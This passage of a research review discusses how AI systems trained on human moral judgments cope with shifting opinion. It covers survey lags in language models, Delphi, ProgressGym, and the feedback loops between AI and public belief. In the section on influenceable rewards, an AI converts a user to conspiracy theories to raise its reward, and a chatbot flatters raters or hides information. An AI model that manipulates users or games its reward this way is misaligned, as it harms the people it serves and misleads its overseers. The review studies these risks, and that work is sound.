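To see how much this matters for AI, Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability, into 147 people who were stable on both measures, 153 who were unstable on both, and 104 who were stable on only one. They then trained neural networks on part of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. In one of the two types of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on choices pooled from all participants. Its error rate differed by only 5 points between those two groups, but it made more errors than the networks trained on individuals for every group.

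Much of that gap would remain even if the networks had learned people's values perfectly. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their values will mispredict 20% of their answers. A system can therefore have a high error rate without having learned the wrong values.

The growth of the errors over time is more informative. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for the least stable group rose with the number of choices made since training. The rise was statistically significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. Steady noise would have kept the error rate level, so something about these people's choices must have been changing. It may have been their attention rather than their values, since they were doing the same task for the third, fourth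 or fifth time.

### A change of mind or noise

Suppose two participants each see the same pair of patients ten times and choose each patient five times. One switches back and forth, while the other chooses A in the first five showings and B in the last five. Both have a response stability of 0.5, but the order of their answers helps tell them apart, because ten coin tosses would produce a single switch halfway through only about once in 500 attempts.

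But the order of the answers does not show why the second person switched. After seeing dozens of patients, they may have decided that time on the waiting list matters more than past drinking, or they may have grown tired and started looking at only one feature. Either would produce the same choices. A developer who wants the person's best judgment should use the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second.

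Keswani's study contains an example of this ambiguity. Participants who answered the repeated pairs consistently relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Mental fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would working out which features they cared about. More sessions would not settle which explanation is right, because Kiley and Vaisey's test can show that a change lasted, but a tired person's shortcut may last as long as a considered conclusion. Keswani and colleagues therefore think that developers need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices.

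### When the noise averages out

Inconsistency matters less when developers pool many people's answers. Suppose 70% of raters usually prefer answer A to answer B, and everyone departs from their usual preference at random 20% of the time. In a single round of questions, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of responses will favour A. A still has a majority, but a smaller one than raters' usual preferences would give it. In a standard reward model, the difference between the scores for A and B would shrink from 0.85 points to 0.49.

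A real shift in public opinion does not cancel out in this way. If many people's views move in the same direction after the developer has collected the ratings, adding more ratings from the same month won't capture the change. For a system that serves millions of people, the more serious question is whether it keeps up with such changes.

### How far behind the surveys language models are

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared estimates from four recent language models with results from the World Values Survey, which is repeated in waves across many countries. They used data from 40 countries and four waves, from about 1999 to 2023. The questions covered topics such as religion, national pride, how justifiable certain acts are and what children should learn at home. The researchers asked each model to estimate what share of a country's people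 would choose each answer. They then plotted the estimates and the survey results on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality.

When the question named a country but no year, all four models put countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions. The average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 units on a map where the typical country is 0.40 units from the centre. To estimate how out of date each placement was, the researchers found the survey wave it matched best and counted the years from that wave to the country's latest.

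| Model | Average years behind the latest survey (95% interval) | Countries where the latest survey was the best match | Share of real change captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.3) | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 (4.0 to 8.1) | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 (2.6 to 7.0) | About 57% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.6) | About 57% | 56% |

For the ten countries that had moved clearly in one direction, the last column compares how far a model moved them with how far they had really moved.

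The lags probably overstate how dated the models are. A model can match an earlier survey wave or the latest one, but not a future one, so random errors can only increase the average lag. The errors also aren't all in the direction an outdated picture would produce. Most countries had been moving towards self-expression, and three of the four models placed them further in that direction than the latest survey did. On the other axis, three models placed countries too close to the traditional end, which does fit an outdated picture. However, the latest surveys took place between 2017 and 2023, so a model that matched them perfectly could still be out of date in 2026.

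The evidence that models flatten change is stronger. In countries where attitudes had moved clearly in one direction, the models captured only about half to two thirds of the movement. In the four countries where attitudes had hardly changed, they showed more movement than the surveys had recorded, though four countries are too few for a firm conclusion. The models did worst in the six countries, including India, Japan and Indonesia, where attitudes had moved one way and then reversed. Across four models and six countries, they reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases, counting only sharp turns that came at the right time and covered at least half of the real distance.

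Telling a model which year to describe barely improved its answer. Daryani and colleagues concede that this was a mild test, since they named the year of the latest survey, roughly the period a model would describe anyway. They also point out that a model may hold information about the past that a simple instruction does not bring out.

An earlier comparison looks more favourable to the models. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive waves of the same survey, using 75 questions that appeared in all three. Both models were closest to the latest wave. But the comparison covered only countries whose opinions the models already fitted well, and the researchers apparently judged that fit by the latest wave, which would bias the result towards it.

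The two results are compatible. Daryani's team also found that the latest wave matched best when they averaged over all countries, and the lag appeared only when they looked at each country separately. Liu and colleagues suggest that models reflect recent opinion because people living today rate their answers and because the internet has made recent text plentiful, but they did not test either explanation.

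Both studies measure how well a model describes or resembles survey answers, not what moral advice it gives. A chatbot that gives an outdated description of Indonesians' views on religion may still follow its developer's written principles when an Indonesian user asks for help. The lag matters most when someone relies on the description itself, for example when a researcher uses a language model as a cheap substitute for survey respondents.

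### Delphi

Delphi was an early attempt to train a system directly on the moral judgments of a crowd. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021, the same month as its first paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Users typed in an action and received a short verdict. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical set of answers: killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

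Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by training a language model on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, drawn from four existing collections. Most of the judgments came from educated, white American crowdworkers. The team took inspiration from a procedure that John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher would collect many people's verdicts on particular cases and look for the patterns behind them. Rawls later extended this into reflective equilibrium, which adds a step where principles can correct the verdicts. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi lacks this step.

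On examples it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowd's judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. That is a good result, but if most examples are situations hardly anyone disputes, such as helping a friend, the average score can be high even if the system does badly where people are divided. When retested, Boerstler's participants also often changed their answers on contested cases, though they almost never did on easy ones.

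According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got Delphi to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days its website carried a disclaimer. Its answers about unfamiliar things could also be arbitrary. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as "bad" but "becoming a cyborg" as "acceptable". The training data covered everyday life, so answers like these probably reflected how people use the words rather than any judgment about machines.

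The team maintained that Delphi described morality rather than prescribed it. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a system that gives moral verdicts cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This objection has more force when opinion is changing. An old opinion poll does little harm, because it carries a date and nobody uses it for advice. Delphi's verdicts carried no date, although its makers had wanted them to suit "our current social and ethical climate". Jiang and colleagues say the verdicts mainly reflect part of the population of the twenty-first-century United States.

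Researchers built two successors to correct Delphi's errors. For Delphi+, they collected questions that the public version had answered badly, had crowdworkers judge them, and retrained the system. In a test of whether it would affirm basic human rights for 213 kinds of people, the failure rate fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. A hybrid version combined Delphi's verdicts with general rules, such as a rule against killing, to find the most consistent overall judgment. Neither version provided a way to follow opinion as it changes.

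Other researchers later tested general-purpose language models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on how well language models handle ethical questions, and found that the tests mainly check whether a model matches human judgments on prepared scenarios. Like training data, such tests become outdated as public opinion changes. If a model's judgments shifted along with public opinion, it would score lower on the old test.

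### Judgments about novel entities

None of this research tracks judgments about novel entities over time. The retest studies used dilemmas about saving lives and lasted a few weeks at most. The comparisons with the World Values Survey spanned many years but dealt with long-established subjects. Nobody appears to have traced how judgments about embryos, organoids or chatbots change in training data, or measured whether models' judgments then lag behind the public's.

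Judgments about novel entities could be either less stable or more stable than judgments about kidneys. Many people form their opinion of something like a chimera while answering, so they could easily think of different considerations in a second survey. But condemnation of human cloning has hardly changed in a generation, and a developer who collected judgments about it in 2001 could still use most of them.

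Training can also change a model's judgments in ways that no rater intended. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that safety training that curbs three small open models' claims to have minds also lowers how much mind they attribute to animals. After this training, the models rated animals at 4.04 on a ten-point scale, compared with an average of 6.25 among people.

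The AIMS surveys illustrate how a lag could affect a chatbot's answers. Among Americans who took a side, support for welfare standards for sentient AI fell from 59% in 2021 to 51% in 2026. If a chatbot had learned from the 2021 responses, its estimate of public support would now be eight percentage points too high. If it had learned only to give the most common answer, it would still be giving the majority's view. If support fell another two points, it would be giving the minority's view, and users would see no change in its answers.

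## Proposals for training AI while human judgments change

A developer who trains an AI system on moral judgments has to decide which ones the system should follow when people change their minds. The developer could use the judgments people hold today, keep collecting new ones, try to predict later ones, or aim for the judgments people would make if they knew more.

If a developer wants a chatbot to reflect what the public thinks, the choice of survey year matters. In the AIMS surveys, 75% of Americans with an opinion agreed in 2021 that sentient AI deserves respect, compared with 64% in 2026.

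| Target | Share in favour of respect | Lead in a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 survey, never updated | 75% | 1.10 |
| Both surveys, with more weight on the recent one | 66% | 0.65 |
| The 2026 survey alone | 64% | 0.58 |
| A straight line continued to 2031 | 53% | 0.12 |

The weighted figure uses a half-life of two years, so a survey's weight halves every two years. The 2021 survey, five years old in 2026, gets a weight of 0.5^(5/2), or 0.18, and the average is (64 + 0.18 × 75)/1.18. The straight line continues the fall of 2.2 points a year. Even if opinion did move in a straight line, sampling error in the two surveys would leave a range of about 47% to 59% for the 2031 figure.

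The last column shows how much higher an answer in favour of respect would score than an answer against it if raters split in the same proportions. The same answer scores higher under all four targets, but its lead is nine times as large with the 2021 survey as with the forecast.

### Fixing the target or updating it

The simplest policy is to collect judgments once and never update them. Outsiders can then examine the training target, and neither a news scare nor an organised campaign can change it. For instance, a system trained on the 1981 figure for Australian approval of IVF would have been closer to the eventual public view than one updated during the 1982 dip. But if the people who supplied the judgments were wrong about something, the system will repeat their error long after the public has corrected it.

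Continual updating avoids this. The developer gathers new ratings at regular intervals and gives older ones less and less weight. How quickly that weight should decline is a matter of judgment. The estimate for respect would be 69% with a half-life of ten years and 64% with one of six months. A shorter half-life lets the system register real changes sooner but also makes it react to passing moods.

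The main objection to updating is that not every shift in opinion is worth following. New ratings would look the same whether people had become less concerned about sentient AI because they learned something or because they felt threatened.

### Predicting where judgments are going

An AI system that only followed majority opinion would have defended slavery for as long as most people did. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes "progress alignment", in which a system learns from history how moral views change and applies the pattern to the present.

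They describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model choices by an agent that cannot see the true state of its surroundings. It has six parts, (S, A, T, Ω, O, U):

- S is the set of possible states of people's values.
- A is everything the AI can say or ask.
- T is the probability that values move from one state to another, given what the AI does.
- Ω is the set of answers the AI might receive.
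- O is the probability of each answer, given people's values and the AI's question.
- U is the score for the whole sequence.

Each step represents a century. Because people from distant centuries such as the thirteenth can't be questioned, the researchers trained language models to stand in for them. They trained copies of two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on text from each of nine centuries, producing 18 models. The 38 gigabytes of text include books, newspapers, laws and speeches from 1221 to 2022. A questionnaire then measures each model's moral outlook as a profile of 19 numbers.

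In the "follow" task, the AI receives judgments from each century in turn and has to match that century's values. Its score is

U = Σₙ cos(φ(ŝₙ), φ(θₙ))

where φ(ŝₙ) is the profile of the people in century n and φ(θₙ) is the AI's profile. The cosine is 1 when two profiles point in exactly the same direction, so over nine centuries the score cannot exceed 9. The "predict" task uses the same data but rewards the AI for resembling later centuries, with more weight on those further ahead. In the "co-evolve" task, the stand-in for the public changes under the influence of both the next century's values and the AI's own output. The score then depends on how far the public's values, not the AI's, have moved along the path that history took.

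Qiu and colleagues compared simple retraining on each new century with two forecasts, one extending a straight line one century ahead and the other extending a curve two centuries ahead. They combined each of the three approaches with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Most methods had two variants, and the table gives the better score.

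| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Co-evolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the latest century | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Straight-line forecast | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curved forecast | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Forecasting helped when combined with RLHF, but DPO without forecasting scored highest on the predict task. Straight-line forecasts never scored highest. On the co-evolve task, models trained using RLHF with forecasting could no longer follow instructions. The researchers call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

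The stand-ins for the public are a weak point. The researchers found that they reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and nearly all of the training text is in English. Each stand-in also began as a modern model, so it may have kept some present-day opinions after training.

A deeper problem is that the predict and co-evolve tasks reward matching the values of later centuries. If values had become worse in some century, a system that foresaw the decline would have scored higher than one that resisted it. Qiu and colleagues say they made no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their scoring treats later values as better, so it does not distinguish progress from drift. They invited other researchers to add tasks and methods, but no direct successor seems to have appeared.

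Forecasts over a few years can fail too. In spring 2023, someone could have extended a straight line through the first two AIMS figures for respect, 75% and 71%, and predicted 62% to 65% for 2026, depending on how they dated the surveys. The actual figure was 64%. The same method would have failed for feelings. The share of Americans who thought AI had emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023, and a straight line would have put it more than three times as far above its 2021 level by late 2026 as it was in 2023. Instead, it returned to its 2021 level. Nothing in the 2023 surveys showed which line to trust, and the successful one was based on a fall that was not statistically significant at the time.

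### Learning reasons, and what people would think on reflection

A developer might do better to learn why people judge as they do. In 1978, one person might have opposed IVF for fear of birth defects and another because it seemed unnatural. They would probably have reacted differently to news of healthy babies. A system that had learned their reasons could adjust to new evidence without a new survey.

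OpenAI has collected data of this kind. After participants had ranked several chatbot answers, it showed them six criteria that an answer might meet and asked them to rate each from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write their own. But people may find their reasons after reaching a verdict, as Haidt argued. A developer could check for this by giving them evidence that ought to matter given those reasons and seeing whether the verdict changes.

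*Bounded Morality* (2026) argues against imitating human judgments at all, because a system that copies them also copies the limits of human attention and reasoning. It proposes that developers expand an AI's capacity for moral reasoning instead. This might help a system take more consequences into account, but the paper defines progress as better performance at a fixed moral objective. Someone still has to choose that objective, and people who disagree about embryos or sentient AI disagree about what it should be.

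The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, put forward in 2004. An AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where people's wishes would agree under those conditions. In principle, the method would keep the changes of mind that come from learning and discard those that come from habit or fear.

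But nobody can observe the improved wishes, so nobody can check claims about them. The result also depends on what counts as an improvement. To extrapolate Leon Kass's view of cloning, a developer would have to decide whether further reflection would confirm his repugnance or remove it, which is what Kass and his critics disagree about. People's improved wishes might also conflict, leaving the AI without guidance on the hardest questions.

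### Giving weight to several moral views

A developer could have the system weigh several moral views instead of choosing one. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to the view that a program has no moral standing and 30% to the view that the program can suffer. A proposed experiment on the program has a value of +1 under the first view and −5 under the second. The weighted value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, so the system would advise against the experiment even though it assigns a higher probability to the first view.

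This approach considers how bad a mistake would be, which a majority vote ignores. It also makes sudden reversals less likely, because a small shift in confidence usually changes the result only a little. Its weakness is that the two views have no common scale. If those who believe the program can suffer put the harm at −2 instead of −5, the total becomes +0.1 and the advice changes. A view that assigns enormous stakes to everything could dominate every decision. The developer also needs a source for the 70% and 30%, and if they come from polls, the developer must again decide which year's poll to use.

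### Leaving contested questions open

An AI system could also take no side where the public is divided. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, comes close to this and describes the aim as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". A model should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, "without taking a stance". It should clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

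OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that if the company had its models decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also argues that greater intelligence will not remove the need for published rules, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs are right. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list August 2026 changes to the Model Spec on teenagers, false premises and models' limits, but none to the rule on moral questions.

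Someone still has to decide which questions a neutral system should treat as contested. A model that stayed neutral on contested questions in 1800 might have presented slavery as a matter on which reasonable people differed. Questions about novel entities are especially hard to classify, because a divided poll may reflect guesses more than disagreement.

The public could help set limits on AI behavior. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. A separate model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

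OpenAI consulted participants, but it chose the prompts and made the final decisions itself, and it did not ask them whether the new wording matched what they had meant. All the participants could read English. The 80% figure may also overstate agreement with the Model Spec, since OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences. The company acknowledges most of these limits, and that a largely automated process may not give its rules enough legitimacy. Even a perfectly fair vote would record opinion at only one moment, so it would have to be repeated.

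### When an AI can change what people want

All of these proposals become harder to carry out if the AI can influence the judgments it is supposed to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a single person whose preferences an AI can alter. In the standard model, a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, where s is the situation, a is the AI's action and s′ is the resulting situation. The paper adds θ, the person's state of mind, so the same step can earn one score under R_θ and another under R_θ′. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s.

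In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. If the AI maximises what Bob wants at each moment and has at least three steps, its best plan is to convert him.

Scoring every step by Bob's original preferences prevents this, but only if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believed in them when the developer asked, the AI will keep him believing and win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Regular retraining may not fix it, because Bob will repeat the preference that the AI has helped to maintain.

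Scoring everything by Bob's final preferences is even more dangerous, because the AI can do anything to him as long as he approves afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can score higher by flattering the rater or hiding information.

They compare eight targets, and each either encourages unwelcome influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. They group coherent extrapolated volition with methods that score everything by one supposedly correct set of preferences. Choosing that set requires a moral judgment, and serving it can still defeat its purpose. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one.

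The most careful of the eight targets allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could come to have

where EU_θ is the expected total score under state of mind θ. Influence is acceptable, in other words, only if the person would be no worse off by the standards they hold before it, after it, or in any other state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The rule would probably also forbid a chatbot to change people's views of embryos or sentient AI in either direction, because some of the people it could produce would object.

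Mathematics cannot determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most readers would welcome, such as the AI teaching Bob to enjoy difficult music. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### A feedback loop between AI and opinion

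*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by ProgressGym lead Tianyi Qiu, examines how such influence could affect a whole population. The paper starts from the fact that language models learn opinions from people and repeat them. A user who hears her own view from a chatbot may take it as independent confirmation and become more confident. Developers then train the next model on what she and others say, so the same evidence counts again.

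In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, to which they give a weight of λ₂, where 1 means that they trust it as much as their own. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong answer. Otherwise it converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 in both directions are enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

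The threshold is harder to reach than this example suggests. The AI in the model adds up its users' beliefs as if each were separate evidence, so its confidence grows with their number. If it averaged them instead, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to discount opinions from larger groups, and that fact-checking works against the loop. The people in the model never talk to one another, and the quantity they estimate has a true value. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have true answers. If there are none, the model can show that a view becomes entrenched but not that it is wrong.

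The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played members of the public. Another copy played an expert who secretly drew its views from theirs. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, initially varied opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can occur among language models instructed to trust an authority, but real people may be more stubborn.

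The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the trend turned downward on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer model version. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after new versions arrived, though only two were statistically significant.

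These results concern the ideas people raised, not the opinions they held. Someone can write about fewer moral subjects without changing their mind about them, perhaps because a new version of the chatbot is better at some other task. Qiu and colleagues say they do not yet know why variety fell. They want randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

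Feedback can also delay change without preventing it. Suppose 64% of people hold some view, and then new evidence would lower that to 40% if everyone judged for themselves. Each year, people form their opinion partly from the evidence and partly from a chatbot that reports the previous year's opinion. If the chatbot has 20% of the influence, support drops to about 45% within a year. If it has 90%, support stays above half for eight years. A survey taken during those eight years would seem to show a settled majority.

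### When the judgments are about AI

The loop is especially hard to escape when the question is what people owe to AI, because AI takes part in the discussion. The month-long British trial showed that a chatbot's warmth can affect how far people believe that AI is conscious. Developers who set a chatbot's manner therefore influence the opinions they may later collect as ratings.

Leading developers do not all handle AI consciousness in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's new principles for its chatbot Claude acknowledge uncertainty about whether it might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". The earlier version, from 2023, was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to a post by Diacoumis on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's Model Spec has moved in the same direction, from having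 models deny that they are conscious to having them express uncertainty. Yet GPT-5.2 still firmly denied being conscious when Comșa asked it in spring 2026. This may be because its training lagged behind the Model Spec, which OpenAI says can happen.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that Anthropic's approach is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain, and Claude expresses that uncertainty to users, who take this as a sign that Claude may have an inner life. Suleyman also thinks that consciousness probably requires a living body, and that an AI that believed it had rights would be much harder to control.

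The point about circularity is sound, but it applies equally to denial. If a developer trains a chatbot to say that it feels nothing, the chatbot's denial is not evidence either, though it may still persuade users. The models Suleyman wants, which do not act as though they have feelings or rights, would also shape what the public believes. A chatbot cannot talk about itself in a neutral way, but some ways are easier to defend. For example, it could tell users that its developer chose how it talks about itself and that what it says does not settle whether it has feelings.

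Before using new ratings, developers could also measure how much their products influence users' moral judgments. They could randomly assign some users to a chatbot that expresses uncertainty about its moral status and others to one that denies having feelings, then later compare the two groups' judgments. Any difference would show how much the chatbot's statements about itself had influenced users. The experiment would not show what people would think if chatbots didn't exist, because even people who never use one read about them and talk to people who do.

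### The case for present judgments

Present judgments have an advantage over the more ambitious targets because the people who live with an AI system can complain about its rules, stop using it or vote for politicians who will regulate it. A forecast of what their grandchildren will think gives them no such control. If 64% of people hold a view and a developer trains its system to act on the opposite one because it expects opinion to shift, the developer has overruled them based on a guess.

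Rules based on present judgments are also more predictable. OpenAI argues that a published standard lets people tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or the result of a fault, and that it limits change by making every change explicit. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour no more than about three months ahead of what OpenAI's models currently do. A system that followed its own estimate of moral progress could change its answers without anyone announcing a new rule.

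It is hard to know whose forecasts to trust, because companies have a stake in the results. A company that sells companion chatbots would profit from a forecast that people will come to value machines as friends, while one that wants to avoid welfare rules would prefer the linear projection in which respect for sentient AI falls to 53%. Outsiders cannot check either forecast until the date it predicts, and by then the company's own products may have helped make it come true.

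These are good reasons to prefer present judgments to predicted ones, but not to keep present judgments unchanged. A developer can collect new judgments openly, publish the date and the sample, and explain each revision. Present judgments have the least authority when a mistake would not harm the people who give them. If an AI system could suffer, a survey about its welfare would not include its answers, and public opinion might change too late to help it.
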